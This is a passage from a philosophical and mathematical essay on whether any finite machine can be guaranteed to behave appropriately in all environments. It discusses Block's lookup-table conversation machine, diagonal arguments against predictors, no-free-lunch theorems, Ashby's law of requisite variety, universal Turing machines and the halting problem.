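In reply to Dennett, Smith argued that the number of situations a person can expect to meet is finite, no matter how improbable the situations we include. To get an upper bound, he multiplied the number of nanoseconds in the longest human life by the number of cubic ångströms (an ångström is roughly the width of an atom) within thirty parsecs, or about a hundred light years, of the Earth. He then multiplied by the number of physical states that each of these small parcels of space and time can be in, and observed that the product is "still comfortably finite".

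Smith multiplies the number of parcels, about 10^103, by the number of states. This gives the number of ways to pick one parcel and one state for it, which is too small because a situation fills all the parcels at once. If each parcel has *k* possible states, there are *k* to the power 10^103 ways to fill them. Even with *k* = 2, this number has far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe, but it is finite, so Smith's conclusion still holds.

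Counting only what the system can sense gives a smaller and more useful number, since nothing else can affect its choice of act. If its senses deliver one of *k* readings at each moment and it runs for *T* moments, it can have at most *k*^*T* complete input histories. We could give it a lookup table that stores a separate response for every possible input history. At each moment, the system would look up its history so far and give the stored response.

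Over the same period, a table of this kind can match any other controller that has the same senses and chooses among a finite number of acts. We can write into the table the act that the other controller would choose after each history. This holds even if the other controller is an infinite mind. So if anything with those senses could behave appropriately throughout some class of environments for *T* moments, a finite table could do so too. Both the table and the infinite mind will fail where the obstacle is a lack of information.

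This reply is stronger than Smith's. Smith limits the situations to those a person can expect to meet, so Dennett could answer that he meant all environmental conditions. Adding environments doesn't enlarge the table, because even infinitely many environments can produce only *k*^*T* histories between them if the senses and the running time stay the same. The reply does need a limit on the running time, since no finite table covers every history of a machine that runs forever.

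Smith adds that a finite set of basic responses does not limit a system to finitely many behaviours, because the system can combine them into sequences of any length. He thinks Dennett should have followed Descartes and written about mechanisms that are biologically or physically feasible, instead of merely finite ones.

### Block's conversation machine

The best-known lookup table in philosophy is the conversation machine in Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block set out to refute a theory of intelligence that descends from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. According to this theory, being intelligent means being able to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

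Block considers conversations that last an hour at most. A typist can produce only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A large team of programmers records every one in which one party's contributions make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might choose those that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on until the hour is up.

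If the programmers have done their work properly, the machine can reply sensibly to anything anyone types. Block says it still "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers, who thought of every one in advance. He concludes that the theory is false and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his excellent moves are no evidence that he is clever.

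Block extends the idea from typing to behaviour in general. The light reaching the eye can vary continuously, but he argues that rounding every stimulus finely enough would make no difference to what the brain does. He also imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and pass on a series of pictures made of black and white dots. There are finitely many such pictures, so there are finitely many sequences of them in a given time. Programmers could in principle list these as well, and a robot with the resulting table would act as intelligently as a person in every possible situation.

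Block admits that the table would be enormous. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues had estimated that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation needs about a hundred sentences, which gives 10^1500 conversations. But he needs the machine only to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

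Responding to an earlier version of Block's paper in 1978, Dennett proposed an amendment under which a system is intelligent if it can produce sensible responses while averting an exponential explosion of search. This means that the resources it needs do not multiply with every further step of the task. Dennett was now appealing to size, as Descartes had. Block replied that "averting" might mean either avoiding the explosion altogether or postponing it for long enough. Under the first meaning, people could count as unintelligent, because human brains may only postpone the explosion. Under the second, some version of Block's machine might qualify as intelligent.

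*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, locates the machine's defect in its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings. We don't have to settle this to answer the question of guarantees, because behaviour can be appropriate whether or not intelligence produces it. Each of the table's entries is a tropism. If the entries are right, no condition that arises within the hour will expose the machine the way moving the cricket exposed the wasp. Dennett's statement that there is always room for one more set of conditions is therefore false for classes of this kind.

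Someone still has to fill in the table, and a correct table can exist mathematically without the designer knowing which one it is. Block considers the objection that the machine could not discuss events that happened after the programmers finished. He replies that the programmers could make the machine imitate a castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years. This is good enough for imitating an intelligent person, but a machine whose job was to report the news would fail because its table, though large enough, would lack the information.

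### How large the table would have to be

The numbers become unmanageable even for machines much simpler than Block's. A vehicle with twenty yes-or-no sensors has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible inputs at any moment. If it only has to decide whether to brake, and can ignore past inputs, its table needs one bit for each possible input, or 128 kilobytes in total, which any cheap memory chip can hold.

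If the right response depends on the last ten moments, the table needs an entry for each of 2^200 possible histories, about 1.6 × 10^60. Even at one atom per entry, it would need more atoms than ten billion Earths contain. If the vehicle reads its sensors ten times a second, these histories cover only one second of driving. Each further moment multiplies the number of entries by about a million, so a table covering about 250 moments, or twenty-five seconds, has more entries than Block's list of conversations.

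So a finite machine can be large enough, as Smith says, but Descartes is right that nobody could build one if every situation needs its own provision.

Engineers have made similar counts. In *Exponential Contingency Explosion*, Haug, Marks and Dembski (2022) asked how many conditions a designer would have to consider for a system of a given complexity. Their simplest example is a washing machine with two sensors, one that detects whether the load is light or heavy and one that detects whether the water is mildly or very dirty. This gives four combinations, which they call contingencies. A design can succeed or fail in each one, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible outcomes, and in only one of these does the design succeed in all four contingencies.

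With *n* yes/no sensors there are 2^*n* contingencies, and the number of possible records is 2 to the power 2^*n*. Twenty sensors give 1,048,576 contingencies, the same as the vehicle, and a number of records that has more than 315,000 digits. If a washing machine may run in a cold, medium or hot room, its surroundings triple the number of contingencies. Any factor that the designers overlooked multiplies the count in the same way. For example, after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, investigators found that the design had not allowed for jaywalking pedestrians.

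Haug and colleagues treat these figures as a worst case, in which the designer knows nothing about the system except how many sensors and surroundings it has. They allow four remedies:

- Physical, financial or social limits rule some designs out, and some contingencies are too improbable to consider.
- Testing finds failures, which the designer can then correct.
- Expertise tells the designer which cases matter. Someone who knows the worst detergent for a washing machine need not test the others.
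- Loosely connected parts reduce the number of combinations. If the effect of each sensor is independent of the others, the designer can assess them one at a time, and twenty yes/no sensors present 40 cases instead of 1,048,576.

The last remedy does not work for the surroundings, whose combinations still multiply. Haug and colleagues note that a crew can sometimes test a system in its actual surroundings before using it. When a warship with the American Aegis combat system arrives in a new area, the crew blocks the ship's weapons from firing and checks whether anything there would set them off.

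Their model fairly measures the work of a designer who must check every case separately. At one test a second, a million cases would take about twelve days, and 2^200 cases would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. But we can't infer from the number of cases how many parts the machine needs, or how many separate facts the designer has to establish.

### One rule for a million inputs

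Suppose the twenty sensors detect obstacles and the vehicle should stop whenever there is one. Then a single rule, "brake if any sensor is on", gives the right response to all 1,048,576 inputs. The vehicle keeps moving when every sensor is off and brakes for the other 1,048,575 inputs. Building it takes nineteen simple switches called OR gates, each of which combines two signals into one. The same nineteen gates also work for all 2^200 histories of ten moments, because the rule depends only on the current input.

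Descartes wrongly supposed that every action needs its own arrangement of organs. One arrangement can produce the right action on any number of occasions if it responds to something they have in common. In a general-purpose computer, for example, the same circuits can carry out any program that fits in memory. Using one rule for many inputs also makes the designer's job easier. If the rule depends only on whether any sensor is on, the designer can establish that it is right for every input by considering two cases, one with all the sensors off and one with at least one on.

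Some sets of responses have no short rule. There are 2 to the power 1,048,576 ways to assign "brake" or "don't brake" to the million inputs, and we can write any of them as a list of 1,048,576 bits. There are far fewer short strings than assignments, so whatever language we choose, fewer than one in a million assignments has a description more than twenty bits shorter than its list. If somebody chose the right response to each input by tossing a coin, the designer would almost certainly need something close to the full table.

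Whether a short rule exists therefore depends on the environment. "Brake if any sensor is on" ignores which sensor is on, how many are on, and what happened a second ago. It is appropriate only where none of this affects whether the vehicle should stop. If a plastic bag blows in front of a vehicle with a lorry close behind it, a sensor comes on and braking may be wrong. The rule has a response for every input, but this does not make the response right in every environment.

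Regularity can also reduce the number of inputs that occur. Suppose that the twenty sensors sit in a row along the bumper, and that any obstacle is a single solid object that switches on an unbroken run of them. Then only 211 of the 1,048,576 patterns can occur, including the one in which every sensor is off. Haug and colleagues similarly point out that most possible arrangements of dots in a picture are random noise that no camera is likely to record. A designer could prepare for only the 211 patterns, but the vehicle would then have no planned response to two people standing in front of it with a gap between them.

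Every compressed controller relies on some regularity of this kind, so a guarantee for it covers only environments where that regularity holds. The class of all environments also includes some where the right act after one history has no connection with the right act after any other. In those environments, Descartes would be correct that each action needs its own arrangement, but human reason would not be a universal instrument either, because nothing a person learned on one occasion would help on the next.

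## What has been proved about one system facing unrestricted environments

In some environments, no system can succeed. A wasp sealed in a jar, for example, can't stock her nest whatever she does. No system can be guaranteed to succeed across a class that includes such environments, but this is uninteresting because it doesn't depend on how the system works. We therefore consider only environments in which some behaviour would succeed, so a system built for any one of them could succeed there. Several theorems show that no single system can succeed in all of these environments. Only some of the theorems depend on the system being finite.

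### Two doors

A robot stands in a corridor that is filling with water. The corridor has two doors that look, sound and feel the same. One leads outside and the other opens onto a deep shaft. In environment *L* the shaft is behind the left door, and in environment *R* it is behind the right door.

No robot gets out in both environments. A robot's actions depend on how it is built and what it has sensed, and until it opens a door it has sensed exactly the same things in *L* as in *R*. It therefore opens the same door first in both environments, or opens neither. If it opens the left door, it is destroyed in *L*, and if it opens the right door, it is destroyed in *R*. If it opens neither, it drowns in both.

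Choosing a door at random doesn't help. A robot that opens the left door with probability *p* survives in *R* with probability *p* and in *L* with probability 1 − *p*, and these probabilities can't both be more than a half.

The proof assumes that the two environments look the same until the robot chooses, that they call for different choices, and that the robot can't undo its choice. It doesn't depend on the robot's size, so a robot with infinitely many parts, or an immaterial mind seeing through the robot's cameras, would do no better.

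The computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave a version with rewards in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007). An agent's first output is either 0 or 1. In one environment, a first output of 0 brings a reward of 1 in every cycle, and a first output of 1 brings no reward in any cycle. In the other environment, the rewards are swapped. Over *m* cycles, an agent that knew its environment would collect a total reward of *m*, but an agent that always starts with the same output would collect nothing in one of the two environments.

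Hutter adds that we shouldn't blame anybody too much for one wrong decision made with too little information, and he suggests counting it as a single mistake instead of the loss of *m* rewards. This is reasonable if we are judging the agent. A guarantee, however, is about whether the robot gets out of the shaft, and the robot is still stuck there even if it chose as well as anyone could have.

For any robot that doesn't use chance, we can also construct a fatal environment by finding out which door it opens and putting the shaft there. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used a similar idea to show how little we can say in favour of any system when the environments are unrestricted. A policy is a rule that gives an act for every possible history. It is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least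 one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class of environments includes all those that a program can simulate.

To see why, suppose a rival does better than our policy in one environment. The two must first act differently after some history. We can describe another environment that produces the same history, then gives the maximum reward forever if the next act is the one our policy chooses, and nothing forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it is not at least as good as ours in every environment. Even a robot that never moves is therefore Pareto optimal. Over an unrestricted class, neither of two policies that ever lead to different results ranks above the other, as with the persistent wasp and the one that moves on.

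The environment in this proof has to store only one finite history and one act. Leike and Hutter point out that a program can therefore simulate the environment even when no program could carry out the policy. So even policies too complicated for any finite machine have simple environments that count against them.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The robot would eventually get out if it could climb back up the shaft and try the other door. Similarly, wrong attempts at a combination lock do little harm. With 10,000 possible codes, any fixed order of trying them puts some code last, so the worst case is 9,999 wrong attempts. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* includes an abstract version of this, with one correct output among *N* and at least *N* − 1 errors in the worst case. Whether this counts as success depends on the stated ends, since it may be good enough for someone with a weekend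 to spend on it but not for someone who has to open the lock within a minute.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, often assume that every mistake can be recovered from. They call this assumption ergodicity, meaning that the system can reach any state from any other. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) examined what happens without it. They studied agents whose prospects are guaranteed, in every environment that a program can simulate, to approach the best still available to them. A robot at the bottom of the shaft meets this standard, since nothing it could do there would be any better.

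To earn such a guarantee, an agent has to keep trying every course of action, because one it has neglected might lead somewhere better. If it keeps having opportunities to destroy itself, one of these trials will eventually do so. Cohen and colleagues call it incapacitation if the opportunities stop, because an agent that can do much in the real world can usually destroy itself. They prove that, with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or incapacitated. The proof doesn't assume that the agent is finite, but it does assume that no course of action brings nearly maximal rewards forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

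Daniil Ryabko and Marcus Hutter, in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008), proved a weaker guarantee. They showed that for certain classes of environments with traps, one policy is guaranteed to get at least as much reward in the long run as the best policy would get after the worst possible start. If the worst possible start is fatal, the guaranteed reward may be zero.

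### Reversing every prediction

Hutter expects these difficulties to disappear in what he calls passive environments, where the agent's outputs don't affect what comes next. In bit prediction, for example, the predictor reads the bits so far, guesses the next one, and then finds out whether it was right. A wrong guess does no lasting harm. We can also allow some mistakes and say that a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many.

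Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that even this is too much to ask of a program. His target was Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a formal method for working out how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, gives the argument for predictors. Let *p* be any program that takes a finite string of bits and always returns a guess at the next one. We build a sequence from it, in which each bit is the opposite of the guess:

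- *x*₁ = 1 − *p*(no bits yet)
- *x*₂ = 1 − *p*(*x*₁)
- *x*₃ = 1 − *p*(*x*₁*x*₂), and so on.

The predictor is wrong about every bit. A short program can generate the sequence by running *p* and reversing each guess. This is a diagonal construction, which uses a system's own rule to build an environment where the system fails. The predictor's guesses follow from its program, so we could print as much of the sequence as we wanted in advance.

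A predictor that guesses whichever bit has occurred more often so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie, gets every bit of the sequence 101010… wrong. At the start there is a tie, so it guesses 0, and the first bit is 1. Now 1 is ahead, so it guesses 1, and the second bit is 0. That makes a tie again, and the same two errors repeat forever, even though the bits already seen soon show a simple alternating pattern.

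The natural patch is a rule for alternation. If the last four bits or more have alternated, the predictor now guesses that they will go on alternating, and otherwise it takes the majority as before. The patched predictor learns 101010… after four mistakes. But we can run the construction again:

| Bits so far | Guess | Reason | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | tie | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | majority | 0 |
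| 10 | 0 | tie | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | majority | 0 |
| 1010 | 1 | alternation | 0 |
| 10100 | 0 | majority | 1 |
| 101001 | 0 | tie | 1 |
| 1010011 | 1 | majority | 0 |
| 10100110 | 0 | tie | 1 |
| 101001101 | 1 | majority | 0 |

The new defeating sequence begins 1010011010, and the block 011010 then repeats forever. This pattern is also obvious once pointed out. The unpatched predictor gets one bit in six right on these blocks, while the patched one gets none, so here too a patch has done some harm.

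We could add a rule for repeated blocks, but we could then defeat the new program, and any later version, by reversing its guesses. The diagonal construction therefore shows that some condition will defeat the program however many patches we add, and it finds each new condition by the same method. Patching the wasp could not show this.

A predictor that uses chance also fails on some sequences. Legg explains that the program generating the sequence can estimate whether the predictor is more likely to guess 0 or 1 next, and then output the other. The predictor will then be right about half the time at best. Legg notes that the statistician Philip Dawid had already shown that every statistical forecasting system has sequences on which its stated probabilities are wrong.

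### Whether an infinite predictor would escape

Here an infinite system can do better than a finite one, although it did no better at the two doors. An infinite predictor could hold a list of all the sequences that any program generates. At each step, it would find the first sequence on the list that agrees with the bits so far and guess that sequence's next bit. Each mistake eliminates at least one wrong sequence, and the right one always remains. If the right sequence is thousandth on the list, the predictor makes at most 999 mistakes.

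No finite program can learn every computable sequence, because the diagonal construction would produce a computable sequence that the program never learned. The difficulty is in listing all the computable sequences, since no program can always tell which other programs will go on producing bits forever. Solomonoff induction, a well-known ideal method, learns every computable sequence, but no program can carry it out. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, traces the problem to a conflict that Putnam had already identified between requiring a predictor to be computable and requiring it to learn everything computable.

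Reversing the infinite predictor's guesses also gives a sequence that defeats it, but no program generates that sequence, so the predictor wasn't supposed to learn it. Toby Ord and Tien Kieu point out more generally in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* (2003) that a diagonal argument leads to a contradiction only if a type of machine can compute its own diagonal function. A machine more powerful than any ordinary computer could reverse the guesses of ordinary programs without contradiction.

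The answer depends on which environments are allowed. If all sequences are allowed, every deterministic predictor, finite or infinite, fails on at least one. If only sequences generated by programs are allowed, every finite program still fails on at least one, but an infinite predictor need not.

Whether a predictor is finite matters only if it runs without limit, because a large enough lookup table can match the infinite predictor for any fixed number of bits. When the running time is unlimited, a predictor with fewer internal states is easier to defeat. A predictor with *n* states must return to an earlier state within *n* steps, and from then on the sequence that defeats it repeats. A predictor with twenty states can therefore be defeated by a sequence that settles into a repeating block of at most twenty bits.

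### How complex a general predictor must be

Since no program can learn every computable sequence, a designer might try to build one that learns all the simple ones. A sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure of simplicity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant.

Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must have a complexity of at least *n*, give or take a constant. The proof builds on the diagonal construction, which defeats a predictor with a sequence that reverses its guesses. Generating that sequence takes only the predictor's program and a few extra bits of code, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor were much simpler than *n*, the sequence that defeats it would have a complexity below *n*,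 so the predictor could not learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*.

Some complex sequences are easy to learn. A predictor that always outputs 0 will learn a sequence of a million coin tosses followed by only 0s, however long the program needed to generate the tosses. The theorem is about learning all sequences up to a given complexity, so it bears on general competence.

Legg also showed that a predictor of about the minimum complexity exists. It runs every program of up to *n* bits in parallel, picks one whose output has matched the sequence so far, and guesses that program's next bit. Some programs eventually stop producing bits, and the predictor must not wait for them, so the designer builds in the number, *h*, of programs that keep producing bits forever. At each step, the predictor waits until *h* programs have produced enough bits, then guesses. After enough steps, only the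 programs that never stop can have produced that many bits, and the predictor settles on one that generates the right sequence.

For *n* = 1,000, there are nearly 2^1001 programs, but writing down *h* takes only about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the predictor adds a constant number of bits. Descartes expected a machine's size to grow with the number of occasions it had to handle. The description of Legg's predictor grows only with *n*, although the number of sequences may roughly double with each extra bit. Legg assumes unlimited time and working memory, but nobody could run 2^1001 programs side by side in practice.

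The number *h* exists, but there is no general method for finding it. If a program could compute *h* from *n*, the designer could build in only *n*, which takes a few dozen bits to write, and the resulting predictor would be simpler than the theorem allows. Watching the sequence does not always make up for this, because Legg proved that some individual sequences can be learned only by complex predictors, even with unlimited bits to learn from.

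Legg points out that Gödel's theorem also limits what we can prove mathematically about powerful predictors. If we proved that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity *n*, we would also have proved that its own complexity is at least about *n*. But any given consistent formal system can prove statements of that kind only up to some limit. Beyond that limit, there are predictors that learn every sequence up to complexity *n*, but the system can't prove this of any of them. A guarantee may therefore be true but unprovable in that system.

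### Disturbances and responses

A predictor that can output either bit always has the correct answer among its options, but a thermostat or a pilot may detect exactly what is wrong and have no suitable response. In 1956 the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby published a theorem about this problem, called the law of requisite variety.

Ashby described his law of requisite variety as a game. One player chooses a disturbance, the other sees it and chooses a response, and a table gives the outcome for each pair. The law applies when, for any given response, every disturbance leads to a different outcome. With *r* disturbances and *c* responses, the second player then can't reduce the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*.

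Suppose there are eight disturbances and two responses. Whatever plan the second player follows, at least one response has to deal with four or more disturbances. By the condition, these lead to different outcomes, so there are at least four outcomes.

For example, a room may gain from one to eight whole degrees on a summer afternoon, and its cooler can remove either four degrees or none. If the cooler stays off for gains of four degrees or less and runs for larger ones, the room ends up one, two, three or four degrees warmer. No plan can give fewer than these four outcomes. If all four are comfortable, two responses are enough. If only one is comfortable, the cooler can produce it for at most two of the eight possible gains.

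The system's finiteness matters here because its number of responses is finite. More memory or a better program would not help the cooler, because it already measures how warm the room is. Eight settings would be enough for eight disturbances. If the number of disturbances had no limit and the condition always held, no finite set of responses could keep the room within a fixed range of temperatures.

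However, the condition often fails. In a suitable environment, the vehicle with twenty sensors could handle all its inputs with only two responses. Braking leads to the same result, a stationary vehicle, for every arrangement of obstacles, so this does not conflict with Ashby's law. Ashby extended the theorem to cover such cases. If a fixed response can lead to the same outcome for up to *k* disturbances, the minimum number of outcomes falls to *r*/(*kc*). With eight disturbances, two responses and *k* = 4, the minimum is 1, so the theorem no longer rules out complete control.

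*The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page from the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, offers bacteria as an exception to the slogan that only variety can destroy variety. A bacterium looking for food can only increase or decrease its random movement, but these two actions are usually enough to bring it to a good spot and away from poisons. This is an exception to the slogan more than to the theorem, whose condition doesn't hold here because many different starting points lead to the same good spot. The bacterium also acts repeatedly, and ten choices between two actions give 1,024 possible responses.

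A system with many responses need not have many parts, either. Seth, in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*, recalls Herbert Simon's example of an ant on a beach, which turns right if there is a clump of sand on its left and left if there is one on its right. Its path is as complicated as the beach, but its rule is simple. So even where the law does apply and requires very varied behaviour, we can't infer that the mechanism must be large.

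### Averages over all environments

The results so far concern single failures, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems, proved in the 1990s, concern average performance. David Wolpert first proved that all methods of learning from examples do equally well on inputs they have not yet come across, if we average over every possible rule connecting inputs with outputs. He and William Macready then proved theorems implying that all methods of searching for the best of many options do equally well on average over all problems, provided they never check the same option twice.

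We can prove the corresponding result for predictors by looking at sequences of three bits. There are eight, and the table shows how many bits two predictors get right in each:

| Sequence | Always guesses 0 | Guesses the majority, or 0 in a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 3 |
| 001 | 2 | 2 |
| 010 | 2 | 2 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 0 | 2 |

Both predictors get 12 of the 24 bits right. Each gets all three right in one sequence, two right in three sequences, one right in three sequences, and none right in one. Every deterministic predictor has the same record, because if we know its rule and the list of its hits and misses, we can work out the sequence bit by bit. Each of the eight possible lists therefore belongs to exactly one sequence. The list with three misses belongs to the sequence that the diagonal construction gives, which is 111 for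 the first predictor and 101 for the second. The argument works for sequences of any finite length, whether or not the predictor is finite.

A similar result holds for systems that act. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) treats environments as sets of probabilities for what each action leads to in each state. It shows that each policy is the only best policy in an equal volume of these environments. To prove this, we start with an environment where one policy is best, and wherever a second policy would choose a different action, we swap the effects of the two actions. The second policy is now best, and swapping does not change the volume of a set of environments. The two doors are the simplest case, where swapping what is behind them means that a robot that always got out now never does.

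The usual objection to these theorems is that they weight every possible problem equally. For sequences, this amounts to assuming that each bit is a fair coin toss, so past bits are no help in predicting later ones. Almost all the sequences in the average are noise. Among those of 1,000 bits, fewer than one in 10^30 has a description shorter than 900 bits. If our surroundings are more regular than that, some predictors will do much better in them than others, and the theorems are no reason to doubt that.

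This is a good objection to the claim that all methods are equally good in practice, but it doesn't guarantee that any method will succeed on every sequence. Each predictor still gets every bit wrong in one of the eight sequences, however we weight them. Sterkenburg concludes that every learning method has to make restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. This conclusion requires no averaging, because it depends only on each method failing somewhere.

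### What Dennett's claim needed

If Dennett meant "all environmental conditions" literally, he was right that every finite mechanism fails in some of them. The two-door example proves this in a few lines, and the same proof covers systems that are infinite or are not mechanisms.

So the claim does not support the view that people are not machines, as it seemed to, because any being that has to act on limited evidence will have blind spots. Dennett concludes that nobody could design people to respond rationally to every contingency. If responding rationally means getting it right, his conclusion is true for the same reason. If it means doing as well as the evidence allows, the example of the doors does not show that such a design is impossible, because a person who opens the wrong door may have been perfectly rational.

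Dennett also claimed, more specifically, that the further conditions would always reveal the system's behaviour as a rigid routine. The doors don't support this, since falling down the shaft shows only that the robot was unlucky. The diagonal construction comes much closer to supporting it. The majority predictor guesses wrong forever on 101010…, even though the pattern is obvious. However the predictor is patched, some other sequence defeats it, and an infinite predictor could have learned all of these sequences. In 1984 Dennett referred to the halting problem, whose usual proof is also diagonal, and this was a better basis for his claim than the patched wasp.

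However, the proof supports him only if the system follows a finite program and runs without any time limit, and the environments include one that produces the opposite of each bit the system predicts. For a simple predictor, this environment is also simple, and a sequence like 101010… could easily occur in practice. As the predictor becomes more complex, the sequence may too, and the proof does not establish how likely anyone is to encounter it.

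## Whether a system that learns escapes the argument

Somebody had to write each new rule for the patched wasp and the patched predictor. A system that learns changes its own behaviour, so Dennett's argument might seem to apply only to systems that can't learn. Learning won't help with the two doors, where a single mistake is fatal. But if a learner survives its mistakes, any particular condition might make it fail only for a while, whereas a list of responses fails in the same way each time the condition comes back.

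### One table for every program

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time. It follows a finite table. For each combination of internal state and symbol in the current square, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

Five rules are enough to add two numbers written as rows of strokes with one blank square between them. The machine starts at the left-hand end in state A:

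- In state A, on a stroke, move right.
- In state A, on a blank, write a stroke, move right and go to state B.
- In state B, on a stroke, move right.
- In state B, on a blank, move left and go to state C.
- In state C, on a stroke, erase it and stop.

The machine fills the gap with a stroke and removes one from the end, so three strokes and two strokes become five. These five rules work for numbers of any size, given enough tape, whereas a table of sums would need an entry for every pair of numbers.

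Turing then showed that one machine, called a universal machine, can simulate any other. Any machine's table is finite, so we can write it on the tape as a string of symbols. The universal machine looks up the rule the described machine would follow, carries it out on another stretch of tape, and repeats, while its own table never changes. In 1962 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky found a universal machine with seven states and four symbols, so its table has only 28 entries.

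A universal machine needs only a new program, and perhaps more tape, to do a new task, whereas the machine Descartes imagined would need new parts. A real computer has too little memory to run every program, but its owner can add more without redesigning the processor.

Even so, a universal machine is not guaranteed to behave appropriately. If we write the wasp's three rules on its tape, it will keep fetching the cricket as she does. Some other program might do better, but something has to find it.

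Combining parts also saves effort within a single program. Kirsh (1991) wrote *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* in reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who built insect-like robots and held that most intelligent activity needs no concepts. Kirsh grants that much behaviour needs none. An insect that feeds on sugar and flees from predators can seem to choose between goals, although its surroundings just switch one activity on and another off. But a creature with concepts can pick out a property that several things share and apply it to something else. If it can think of twenty things and twenty properties, it can form 400 simple judgements from those forty elements, and more if it can join judgements together. It can therefore describe situations that nobody listed for it, though it still has to work out what to do in them.

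### Learning by generating and testing

In an essay reprinted in *Brainstorms*, Dennett proposes an account of how a system finds new responses. The essay discusses the Law of Effect, the principle that animals repeat actions that have brought rewards, and describes a series of increasingly flexible creatures. Natural selection fixes the responses of the simplest ones. "Skinnerian creatures", named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out responses and keep those that bring rewards, but this is slow and may kill them. More advanced creatures have what Dennett calls an inner environment, a part of the brain that accepts or rejects possible actions before the creature tries them. This "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead", a phrase Dennett borrows from the philosopher Karl Popper. Experience can also change the inner environment, so a creature can learn how to learn.

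In the method programmers call generate-and-test, one part of a system proposes candidates and another accepts or rejects them. Dennett argues that all genuine learning must involve this method at some level. Suppose a system ends up with a design it did not have before. The system did not learn the new design if a programmer supplied it or if the old design already ensured that it would appear. Otherwise, the old design left the outcome open, and something unplanned, from inside or outside the system, helped to settle it. The result will be better than chance only if the old design can reject bad contributions.

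This shows that a learner needs some prior means of handling unplanned input, but it is less clear that the learner must propose and reject candidates. A thermometer that averages its last hundred readings improves its estimate without doing either, unless we stretch "generate" and "test" to cover any useful response to data.

Dennett is more persuasive about how general the results of learning can be. In another essay in the same book, he imagines being robbed at gunpoint for the first time. He hands over his wallet, though nobody has trained him to do this for men with guns or women with bombs. He has learned that it is wise to do what a dangerous person wants. But he says that if people still handed over their wallets after seeing that the gun was empty, we would have to admit they were little better than wasps.

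Suppose the wasp is a learner of this kind. Her generator varies the order of her steps, and her tester keeps any order that ends with a cricket in a closed burrow. After some futile rounds she tries pulling the cricket straight in. This works, so she keeps doing it, even at sites where flies are common. Since she closes the burrow and leaves for good, she never finds out that a fly's grubs have eaten her own, and her tester counts the nest as a success.

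A tester, like the frog by its pond, can respond only to physical features. Dennett accepts that the tester improves behaviour only if those features normally go with the right function. In a footnote, he says that the whole point of generate-and-test is to let computers solve problems "they cannot be guaranteed to solve". His account of learning therefore does not include a guarantee of appropriate behaviour.

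### Noticing one's own repetition

Hofstadter suggested that a system could instead escape the wasp's predicament by noticing that it is repeating itself. *Sphexishness and Capability* (von Bülow, 2004) quotes his description of antisphexishness as "a general sensitivity to patterns" and an ability to break out of loops of all sorts. One of Hofstadter's students later wrote a program that monitors its own processing so that it can recognise when it has fallen into a repetitive pattern and break out.

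A monitor of this kind is more general than a patch about crickets, because it could interrupt any activity. But repetition is often useful. Von Bülow points out that we breathe in and out all the time and usually go to bed every night, and we shouldn't try to break either pattern. The monitor has to recognise repetition that won't achieve anything, which is much harder than recognising repetition itself. The wasp on the sandy slope, for example, was right to keep trying.

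In *Elbow Room*, Dennett used the halting problem to argue that no system can monitor itself perfectly. Suppose a program *H* could always determine correctly whether any given program would eventually stop on a given input. We could then write another program, *D*, which takes the text of a program and uses *H* to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. *D* runs forever if *H* outputs "yes" and stops if *H* outputs "no".

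Now we give *D* its own text. If *H* answers that *D* will stop, *D* runs forever, and if *H* answers that *D* will run forever, *D* stops. *H* is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. Therefore, no monitor can catch every endless computation without ever interrupting one that would have finished.

The proof assumes unlimited memory. A machine with twenty bits of memory and no new input has 1,048,576 possible states. If it runs for more steps than that, it must have returned to an earlier state and will never stop, so a separate monitor can detect this by counting steps. For a machine with a thousand bits, the monitor might have to count about 10^301 steps, so the method works only in principle.

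The halting problem rules out a perfect monitor, but a monitor with a time limit can still be useful. It can stop every endless computation, though it will also stop some that would have succeeded.

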